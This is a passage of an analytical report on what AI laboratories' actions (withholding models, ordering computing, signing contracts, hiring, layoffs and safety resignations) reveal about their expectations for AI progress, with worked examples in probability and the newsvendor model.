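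Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was less hidden, because an independent tester had measured it. On 28 October 2026, when only selected users had access, Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index, nine points above its predecessor. Anyone who compared only models on general sale would have missed it, but forecasters didn't have to rely on Google's claims about its ability.

It is reasonable to assume that leading laboratories are a few months ahead of their products. Competition usually limits how long a laboratory can profitably hold a model back, and Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. The existence of unreleased models is not enough to support claims of a secret breakthrough that puts one laboratory years ahead. Such a claim would need separate evidence, such as a proof or a test result that no public model could have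 produced.

### When restraint is good evidence

Holding back a model is better evidence that it is powerful when the delay costs the company sales. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, or about $8 billion over the nine weeks between the Mythos announcement and Fable 5's release. If an immediate release would have raised revenue by 5% (an invented figure), waiting cost about $400 million. But if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers, waiting cost it much less. OpenAI gave up no comparable sales when it held back GPT-2.

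The company should also give a reason that outsiders can check later, rather than say only that its model is "too powerful." In April Anthropic could not safely publish the details of flaws that nobody had repaired, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Changing the document would change the fingerprint, so when Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can confirm that it had them in April.

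Giving outside testers access usually adds the most evidence. In the invented example, citing danger raised the probability of a big leap from 20% to 33%. Suppose that half of the companies that cite danger and have made a big leap would also let independent experts test the model and publish the results, but only 5% of those that cite danger without a big leap would. The likelihood ratio is 10, so agreeing to the tests would raise the probability from 33% to 83%, even before the results came out.

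The testers' independence also matters. Glasswing's partners received free use of Mythos, and some sell security products of their own, so their praise deserves less weight than the AI Security Institute's measurements. The curl maintainers' results are especially useful because they published them even though Mythos had found almost nothing.

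## What does spending on computing reveal about a company's expectations?

A company that orders computing power years ahead commits money it may not yet have. Large orders therefore look like evidence that its executives believe their own forecasts. Modest orders look like evidence that they don't, as Patel argued to Amodei in their February 2026 interview.

### The argument between Patel and Amodei

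Patel argued that AI workers of Nobel Prize calibre would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so a company that expected to have them by early 2027 should want the biggest data centre it could get. But Amodei had recently been stressing that Anthropic bought computing more responsibly than its competitors. Patel thought such caution made sense for someone who expected slower progress.

Amodei replied that trillions in sales might follow one or two years after powerful AI existed, or possibly as many as five. Yet he had to decide in early 2026 how much computing Anthropic would pay for in 2027. Its annualized revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year.

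In his example, Anthropic buys $1 trillion of computing a year, and even $800 billion of revenue would bankrupt it. That example leaves no margin. Elsewhere in the interview, he assumed $150 billion of revenue on $100 billion of computing, split evenly between serving customers and research. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion of revenue needs about $667 billion of computing.

| Revenue growth from $10 billion | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Left after a $667 billion computing bill |
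|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $333 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | −$417 billion |
| Tenfold a year, starting a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | −$567 billion |

Revenue of $800 billion would cover this smaller bill. Fivefold growth would fall far short, as would tenfold growth that started a year late. So Amodei was right about the danger, though his example exaggerated it.

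Patel replied that if banks and drug companies were slow to hire the geniuses, Anthropic could have them start companies or do AI research. Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on computing would bring substantially more than spending $300 billion, since returns to research diminish. Patel said it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei conceded there would be some gain, but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first.

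Amodei also argued that the industry was building for his forecast. He estimated that it was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and tripling that amount every year, which would give about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

Patel said near the end that Amodei's position was compatible with the view that AI is ten years away from generating trillions of dollars of value. The two are compatible, but Anthropic's modest purchases don't show that Amodei holds that view.

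### How much should an uncertain company order?

Economists have a standard model for ordering before demand is known, the newsvendor problem, which takes its name from a seller who must buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose each unit of computing costs c, and brings in p if customers want it and nothing if they don't. A company that has already ordered Q units is considering one more. The extra unit costs c for certain, but earns p only if demand turns out to be above Q. It is worth buying as long as

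p × (chance that demand exceeds Q) > c

The company should stop when the two sides are equal, which happens when

chance that demand falls short of Q = (p − c) ÷ p

The right-hand side is the profit margin as a share of the price. In Amodei's example, $2 of computing supports $3 of revenue, so the margin is one third. The company should order computing up to the level where there is a one-in-three chance that demand falls short.

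For an example in dollars, suppose a company's median forecast for its 2027 revenue is $500 billion. Its forecast probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a one-in-five chance of revenue below $250 billion and a one-in-five chance of revenue above $1 trillion.

Under the standard rule, a loss counts in proportion to its size. But a loss that leaves a company unable to pay its suppliers can put it out of business, so the company may also limit the chance that revenue will fall below its computing bill.

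| Ordering rule | Revenue the computing could support | Yearly bill | Chance that revenue is below the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for tenfold growth | $1 trillion | $667 billion | 64% |
| Match the median forecast | $500 billion | $333 billion | 31% |
| Maximise expected profit | $351 billion | $234 billion | 18% |
| Keep the risk to 10% | $261 billion | $174 billion | 10% |
| Keep the risk to 5% | $194 billion | $129 billion | 5% |

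With a 10% limit, the company orders about half of what its median forecast implies and about a quarter of what tenfold growth would require. An outsider who assumed the order matched the median forecast would conclude that the company expected $261 billion of revenue, when it expected $500 billion.

The 10% limit is close to how Amodei has described Anthropic's planning. At a conference in December 2025, he said the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said this two months before Patel challenged him, so he didn't invent the explanation for the interview.

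Patel's suggestion about using the geniuses in-house also fits into the model. If computing that customers don't want is worth s to the company as research, the right-hand side becomes (p − c) ÷ (p − s). With p = 3, c = 2 and s = 1, it rises from one third to one half, so the most profitable order rises to the median forecast. But the company can't use in-house research to pay suppliers when their bills fall due, so the limit on bankruptcy risk stays the same unless investors will lend against the research. The two men's disagreement depends largely on how much investors would lend.

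In the first half of 2026, Anthropic devoted about 80% of its computing spending to research and development, well above the half in Amodei's example. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported from the company's prospectus for its stock-market listing that it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers.

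### The same order from a believer and a doubter

A modest order for computing may reveal little about a company's expectations, as a simpler case shows. Suppose a company's revenue in 2027 will be either $200 billion or $1 trillion. It will be $1 trillion only if powerful AI arrives in time and customers also start paying for it in time.

In a hypothetical example, one company is 90% sure that powerful AI will arrive, and another gives it a 15% chance. Both think there is a 60% chance that customers would then pay quickly enough to bring in $1 trillion in revenue. The first company therefore has a 54% chance of earning that much, and the second has a 9% chance. Under the standard rule, a company should order enough computing for $1 trillion in revenue only if the chance of earning it is at least two in three. Both companies therefore order enough for $200 billion and pay the same $133 billion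 bill. The order has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it is no evidence of which company believes in powerful AI.

A third company is certain about the AI and 85% sure that the customers will come. It would like to order enough computing for the trillion-dollar case, but that would carry a 15% risk of ruin. Because it accepts at most a 10% risk, it has to keep its computing bill to $200 billion or less.

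Real companies face more than two possible outcomes, so their orders reveal slightly more than this. A very large order is more informative than a modest one because a cautious company with doubts about revenue would not place it, though a careless company might. Amodei told Patel he had the impression that some competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet".

Anthropic's revenue has since followed the fast path fairly closely. It was running at about $81 billion a year on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It had grown by 11% to 12% a month since May, and two more months at that pace would bring it to about $100 billion, the tenfold growth that Amodei had been unwilling to bet on in full.

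Anthropic bought much more computing as its revenue came in. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that between May and October the company signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Amodei's explanation predicts this, since he had said his uncertainty was about revenue. But a company that had privately doubted its technology would also have bought more once customers appeared, so the purchases support his account only slightly.

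The slowdown he feared may also have begun. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion for July to September and returned to an operating loss. Revenue rose by 46% from the second quarter to the third, down from roughly 150% from the first to the second.

### Money spent, contracts signed and plans announced

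Headline figures for AI investment often combine money a company has already spent, contracts for future spending, and announced plans. A contract commits the company to future payments, though sometimes with ways out, while an announced plan commits it to very little.

The four largest spenders raised their capex plans for 2026 during the year, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*:

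| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

By the end of September the companies had spent more than $515 billion, including over $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% on a year earlier. Their spending plans are fairly reliable because they cover the current year and are updated every quarter. Even so, Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it expected less from AI.

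Contracts commit companies to spending much further ahead. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that hadn't started. Anthropic, a far smaller company, reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments in November, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total a week earlier excluded a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments.

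Anthropic's commitments look less reckless when spread over time. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026, which is less than a year's revenue at the October rate. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The commitments up to 2030 average about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. At Amodei's ratio, that would support about $176 billion of revenue, roughly twice the present rate. Anthropic can sign more contracts later, but so far it has not committed to anything close to a trillion dollars a year.

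Companies may announce more computing spending than they have contracted for, as OpenAI's figures show. In November 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the cut was smaller than it looks. Part of the $1.4 trillion was firm, including $250 billion of cloud services that Microsoft said OpenAI had contracted to buy.

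Nvidia, the chip maker, signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built data centres with Nvidia's chips. By February 2026 the companies had settled on $30 billion instead. Counting the full $100 billion as spending would have overstated the investment by $70 billion.

### Borrowed money and suppliers who lend

The four big cloud companies used to pay for data centres comfortably out of their profits. Fitzgerald puts their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, at $62 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter.

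This makes their spending somewhat better evidence than it was two years ago, because a company that has to borrow must give something up to build data centres, while one with $209 billion to spare can build them just in case. Their lenders' confidence is weaker evidence, because a bank that lends to Amazon expects to be repaid from Amazon's shops and ordinary cloud business even if AI disappoints.

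*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In its Financial Stability Report, published in late November, the Bank warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one area more likely to spread to others. It also called share prices "stretched" on some measures and dependent on AI delivering the profits that investors expect. The Bank was judging whether lenders will be repaid, which is separate from whether the models work, since railways and fibre-optic cables were useful even though they ruined investors.

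In a "circular" deal, a supplier finances its own customer. Forlini reports that Anthropic could receive up to $42 billion in financing from the chip maker Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic, buy access to its models and compete with it.

When a chip maker finances a customer's purchases, the spending is weaker evidence of what either company expects. Suppose a chip maker lends an AI company $10 billion to buy chips that cost $4 billion to make. If the AI company fails and the chips are worthless, the chip maker loses the $4 billion it spent making them. The AI company has put in none of its own money, so together they have risked $4 billion, although each appears to have bet $10 billion on AI.

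It is also easy to count the same expectation twice. Kahn reports that by October Anthropic had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. When Google builds a data centre to fulfil its part of the deal, that is evidence that Google expects Anthropic to pay, not a second, independent judgement that AI will succeed.

### Demand and rivalry

The cloud companies' capital spending mostly shows how much demand they expect, and that demand could come from products much less capable than powerful AI. Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it reports its results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google in October. Amazon talked about its cloud business, which it thinks can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If more offices adopted today's models, they could use the capacity of many data centres even if the models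 didn't improve.

Much AI computing doesn't go to the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the best-funded laboratories together probably used less than half. Their share may have grown since, because their computing was growing faster than the world's total.

Capital spending is also a poor guide to when a company expects advances in AI. Google says its servers generally have useful lives of six years and its data centres seven to forty. A company that expects a breakthrough in 2027 could buy the same servers as one that expects steady growth until 2032.

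Rivalry makes the spending even harder to interpret. Patel's point was that a trillion dollars of computing is worth more if a competitor is buying it, and that applies to every company in the market. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in being too slow. Like the carmakers that funded self-driving, he may be spending as insurance against falling behind. And if Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are each spending partly because the others are, their budgets should largely be treated as a single piece of evidence.

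The total spending suggests that the biggest buyers are preparing for fast growth in demand, but not for the trillions in yearly revenue that Amodei expects before 2030. Amodei expected the industry's computing to roughly triple every year. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars on capex in 2027, which would be about 37% more than in 2026. Other companies are building too, and a dollar buys more computing each year, but the gap between 37% growth and tripling is large.

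### How much computing went into Claude?

Outsiders sometimes estimate the size of a company's models from its spending, and the models' ability from their size. Figures published on 4 December by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, undermine both steps. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to an OpenAI proposal for limits on AI progress, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each. Public estimates of the computing used had typically been too high.

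Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take only a small share of Anthropic's spending. As a rough calculation, if a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the training would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Training one such model would use about 1.4% of that. The rest pays for experiments, other models and serving customers, so the total is very weak evidence of the size of any one model.

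Anthropic had corrected outsiders before, stating that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (Willison, 2025). People who follow the subject closely still overestimated the computing behind its models in 2026. In the replies to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes, lowered his guess for some Claude Opus models from the equivalent of 50,000 chips to 25,000.

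Nesov also pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The figure is also convenient for Anthropic, because California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than that. According to backslashN, the figure includes the later stages of training, so Anthropic didn't get under the threshold by leaving those out.

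Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, though he still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. For example, Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, uses Kaplan's data to show that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, helped raise scores on a general index of ability from 127 for GPT-4o to 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than any of them, but scored only 137.

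A laboratory can make a much better model without a much bigger training run, so flat spending is not a reliable sign that progress has stopped. A company may also delay training for reasons other than a loss of confidence. In late November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks, citing concern that AI was starting to improve itself.

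## What do hiring, layoffs and resignations reveal?

AI laboratories spend much less on staff than on computing, but outsiders can learn more about the staff because companies advertise jobs and employees list them on their résumés. Boyuan Li, a finance researcher at the University of Florida, used résumés to check what managers said about AI against what their companies did.

### Do companies that talk about AI hire for it?

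Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, studied 20,135 quarterly observations of 721 US public firms outside the technology sector from 2016 to mid-2024. Li measured "talk" by using software to find the 100 terms most similar to "AI" in each year's earnings calls, counting them in managers' prepared remarks, and using ChatGPT to keep only passages about a firm's own AI work. Li measured "walk" as the share of a firm's positions that employees describe with AI terms on their résumés.

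The July 2025 version of the study counts talk about AI work already under way, while the 2026 version, a conference poster also titled *AI Washing*, counts talk about plans. The poster is a better test of whether firms keep their promises, because a firm that truthfully describes its current AI team hasn't promised to expand it.

| | July 2025 paper | 2026 poster |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as talk | Current AI work inside the firm | Planned AI work inside the firm |
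| Does more talk predict more AI staff at the same firm? | No | No |
| Three-day return with more talk | +0.25% | +0.2% |
| Return about a year later | −1.2% if no AI staff follow | −1.9% |
| Return over about a year with more AI staff | +25% | +9.3% |

The returns are relative to the market, and "more" means an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much firms vary. In the 2025 paper, one standard deviation in AI staff is about 1.2% of a firm's positions, while the average firm had 0.4% of its positions in AI. Few firms make such a large change. The estimated return also fell from 25% to 9.3% between versions, so a forecaster shouldn't rely on its exact size.

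Li's main finding is that when a firm talked about AI more than it usually did, its share of AI staff did not grow noticeably over the next two years. Firms that talked about AI more than others tended to have more AI staff later, but mainly because large, well-funded firms both talk more about AI and hire more AI staff.

Before 2019, talk about AI was more reliable and did predict later hiring within the same firm. Hardly any US public firms mentioned AI on earnings calls in 2016, but about 20% did by mid-2024. Managers probably had less reason to exaggerate when few investors were listening for mentions of AI.

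In the 2025 paper, companies with one standard deviation more AI staff also had roughly 25% more AI patents in the next quarter, and the link lasted at least two years. More talk about AI was associated with about 3% fewer AI patents.

Managers talked more about AI when they had more to gain. After ChatGPT's launch, chief executives whose wealth depended heavily on the share price increased their talk about AI far more than those whose wealth depended little on it, but their firms showed no clear difference in AI hiring. According to the same poster, firms talked much more about AI on calls held within a week of selling new shares, when the market's reward for such talk was about seven times as large as usual. The poster also reports 246 cases between 2016 and mid-2022 in which a firm talked about AI and then hired no AI staff for two years.

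These results concern companies that adopt AI, so they are only indirect evidence about the laboratories that develop it. They are also only correlations, and a firm whose business is improving may hire AI specialists and see its shares rise without one causing the other. Employees can add fashionable terms to their résumés, as managers do in speeches. Another study, summarised on the Oxford Law Blogs (2024), found that firms that disclosed AI work went on to grow faster in sales, employment and investment. Larger and younger firms disclosed more, so the faster growth may partly reflect the kind of firm that discloses.

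Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, similarly found that Chinese listed companies' AI claims did not predict their later investment in AI, using data from 2018 to mid-2025. They measured claims by multiplying the frequency of AI terms in financial reports by an AI model's rating of how exaggerated each company's investor slides looked. The gap between claims and investment was wider at companies that had trouble raising money. Long-term investors, such as social security funds, sold shares in the companies with the largest gaps, in some cases after visiting them.

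The Chinese study supports Li less strongly than it seems to. Its measure of talk already includes exaggeration, so a poor match with investment is less surprising. Wen and Guo also report that real investment leads to better patents, but this finding is partly circular because patents are one of the three components of their investment measure.

### Companies that understate their AI

A company may also say less than it could about its AI work, to keep rivals from learning of it. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, calls this "AI hushing". Each year, Ju ranks firms from 1 to 10 against their peers, once by how much AI investment they disclose and once by how much they actually invest in AI. A firm that ranks 9 for disclosure and 4 for investment is overstating its investment, and one with the ranks reversed is hushing.

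Ju found that competition led firms to overstate on the whole. Strong technological rivals give a firm more reason to impress investors, but also more reason to keep secrets. In a later version of the study, the effect disappeared among firms with the most to lose from revealing secrets, and firms that overstated under competitive pressure attracted more capital but ran less efficiently than firms that reported accurately.

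AI laboratories have valuable secrets, so their silence is weaker evidence than the robot maker's in the lorry-unloading example. Anthropic had METR's most informative evidence redacted, although some of it might have impressed investors.

### Would a company about to automate engineering hire engineers?

Sceptics often point out that AI laboratories forecast the automation of engineering while hiring engineers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing that its core business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI improve AI (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Yet the company grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

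OpenAI was hiring too, and its number of advertised jobs had apparently not fallen since March. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports that 21 chip-related jobs made up 3% of OpenAI's openings that month, which implies a total of about 700. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page built from public job listings, showed 749 open roles on 21 August 2026, sixteen days before OpenAI announced its automated research intern.

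The sceptics' argument assumes that a company has a fixed amount of engineering to do. The number of engineers it needs is really

worthwhile work ÷ work done per engineer

If AI makes each engineer three times as productive and the amount of worthwhile work grows fivefold, the company needs 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7 times as many engineers. If the work only doubles, it needs a third fewer. Anthropic's growth shows how quickly the amount of worthwhile work can rise. Its revenue per employee went from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year while its staff roughly tripled, so a company can need far fewer people per dollar of revenue and still hire thousands. These figures don't show that AI made the staff more productive, because better models would have raised revenue however productive the staff were.

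The agents may also have too few people to direct them. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Anthropic's agents spend more time waiting for human input than working. Another employee could put some of those idle agents to use.

Hiring can pay off even if the job will soon disappear. Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer costs $1 million a year, contributes nothing for three months while learning the job, and then produces work worth $1.5 million a year. After nine months, the engineer has cost $750,000 and produced $750,000 of work. A company should therefore still hire if it expects AI to take over the job in eighteen months, but not if it expects that in six. Hiring engineers in September 2026 is mild evidence that managers don't expect full automation by the following spring, and almost no evidence of what they expect by 2028.

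### Fewer juniors

The kinds of people Anthropic hires have changed more than the number it hires. Wilmers and colleagues reported in a study of the company's workforce that the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. The number of juniors has probably still risen. If technical staff grew at the same rate as the whole company, Anthropic now has more than three times as many juniors as in early 2025.

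In an April survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company wanted more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before" (The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*).

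The timing supports the view that AI agents reduced demand for juniors. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study's finding that advertisements for juniors fell especially sharply after December 2025, when programmers began handing whole projects to agents. But Anthropic was also becoming much richer and better known, so it could attract experienced people who might have turned it down earlier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), relaying an article in the Guardian, says that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also sells AI agents, so it benefits from claims that they replace many people.

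The hiring figures are still better evidence than the survey answers, because a company that stopped hiring useful juniors just to get publicity would lose the work they could have done. The figures suggest that AI has taken over much of what junior engineers did at Anthropic, but not that it can replace the senior engineers the company is competing to hire.

### What job advertisements can show

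Denain and Hutcheson, writing for Epoch AI, categorized the laboratories' advertised jobs in March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related work had grown from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Research's share could be low because AI was doing the research, but it would also fall if a company kept hiring researchers at the same rate and hired many more salespeople.

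The share of jobs that help customers adopt AI is more revealing. It rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson conclude that customers are struggling to make full use of the products. That fits both Amodei's and Patel's explanations of slow uptake.

Job advertisements can also reveal products before a company announces them. OpenAI advertised 15 jobs for a consumer device, including one for an engineer to build the imaging system of a portable, battery-powered product. A company has little reason to advertise such jobs falsely, since applicants would soon discover that the project didn't exist. The advertisements are good evidence that OpenAI was working on a device, but very weak evidence that it will succeed.

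Counting job advertisements is less reliable. One advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and FirstIn lists an OpenAI research job that had been open for more than three years. Some advertisements are also closer to claims than to conduct. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, found that about a quarter of US postings mentioning AI between July 2024 and June 2025 did not make clear how the employer would use it.

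Some changes at the laboratories would be much stronger evidence that AI was about to replace engineers:

| Change | Why it would matter | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The number of engineers falls while revenue and computing keep growing | The company needs fewer people to turn computing into products | Rivals are hiring them away |
| Senior technical hiring falls as junior hiring did | AI is supplying judgement as well as code | A shortage of cash |
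| Fewer staff help customers adopt AI while sales keep rising | The product works more like an employee who can start alone | Outside consultants have taken over the work |
| New engineers get short contracts instead of shares earned over several years | The company doubts it will need them for long | Shareholders object to new shares |

Each change alone could have a cause other than automation, though a shortage of cash would be hard to reconcile with rising spending on computing. Two or three of the changes together would be hard to explain without automation.

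### Layoffs blamed on AI

Cutting staff looks like a stronger commitment than changing whom a company hires. In early 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half its workforce and said it would use AI to automate more work. Amazon laid off 16,000 people in January, less than a year after its chief executive predicted that AI would shrink its corporate staff. The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit (and the Blame)* describes both cases. It also cites a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, 59% of whom admitted emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial problems.

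A company that needs to save money will cut jobs whether or not its AI works, so although the layoff is real conduct, the reason the company gives for it is weak evidence of what AI can do. Even Sam Altman, whose company sells the technology, says that some firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. AI can also cause layoffs by competing for a company's customers, which doesn't show that AI can do the employees' work. The education company Chegg, for example, cut 45% of its staff after AI reduced its traffic and revenue.

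If AI were replacing workers widely, companies that adopted it early should be advertising fewer jobs. In a Federal Reserve staff note, *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) examined job advertisements from more than a million US firms from September 2023 to November 2025 and found no such drop. Even if AI had caused all of the small difference they measured, it would have raised postings in 2025 by only 0.04% to 0.13%.

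The finding has important limits. To measure adoption by individual firms, Liu and Webber used earlier job advertisements asking for AI skills, which might miss a firm that replaced its call centre with a chatbot. They looked at total postings, which can stay level while one occupation shrinks and another grows. Their data also end just as AI agents became much more useful.

Studies of younger workers find signs of change. Fortune (2026) reported that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson found a 13% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Anthropic's economists saw tentative signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into exposed jobs, but no systematic rise in unemployment, according to TechInformed.

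One of those economists, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he did not see a "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". A month earlier, Amodei, his company's chief executive, had argued that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology, as Fortune reported. The statements are compatible because Amodei was talking about the future. But McCrory's deserves more trust as a description of the present because it makes the company's product look less powerful than Amodei's does.

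A company's conduct after a layoff is better evidence of what its AI can do than its explanation for the layoff. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said the company had stopped hiring. In May 2025 he told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again.

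This was only a partial reversal, because Klarna kept the assistant and its total workforce remained far smaller than before. The AI could evidently handle many conversations, but not the whole job to the standard Klarna wanted. Klarna was preparing to list its shares when it made its boldest claims. An outsider who waited a year to see whether Klarna rehired would have had a much better estimate of what the assistant could do.

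### Resignations over risk

Resignations can show what individual employees believe, which hiring figures cannot. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Digital Market Reports (2026) reported that he called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

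Leaving a laboratory is expensive. Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reports. It had at most about 5,300 employees, so it spent an average of at least $595,000 on each over the six months, mostly in shares. An average employee who leaves gives up more than $1 million a year in future pay, though a researcher may soon find another well-paid job. Coxon also left about two months before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing.

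Employees normally keep the shares they have already earned, so resigning usually costs them only future pay. Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later dropped the condition.

Sacrifices like these are good evidence that a person is sincere, but much weaker evidence that the person is right. Robinson criticized OpenAI's culture, which he had seen at work every day. Coxon was well placed to judge how Anthropic behaved, but nobody can judge from direct experience whether AI will cause extinction.

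A single resignation is also weak evidence about a company with thousands of employees. Suppose a careful laboratory averages one public resignation over safety a year and a reckless one averages three (invented figures). If employees decide independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 63% at the careful laboratory and 95% at the reckless one, which is only 1.5 times as likely. The chance of three or more is 8% at the careful laboratory and 58% at the reckless one, or about 7 times as likely. In practice, one public resignation may encourage others, so a cluster is weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

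Short tenure can result from fast hiring alone, so it isn't evidence of mass departures. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026)). If a company tripled its staff in a year at a steady growth rate and nobody left, its median tenure would be under eight months.

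Colleagues who stay may also think the danger is serious. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. He and Coxon both take the danger seriously but made different decisions about working at Anthropic. Their concern makes it harder to dismiss the laboratories' talk of powerful AI as marketing that insiders don't believe. But it doesn't show that the laboratories have a secret system more capable than those they have described, because people can fear where AI is heading without having seen such a system.

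On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading laboratories. If many take his advice, the people who remain will be less worried on average, so their staying should reassure outsiders less.

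## What do contract terms reveal?

An employee who resigns over safety gives up future pay, and a company can also put money at stake by signing a contract. Unlike a press release, a contract can specify who pays if a claim turns out to be false, as the robot maker's contract did in the lorry-unloading example.

### Who pays when the car crashes?

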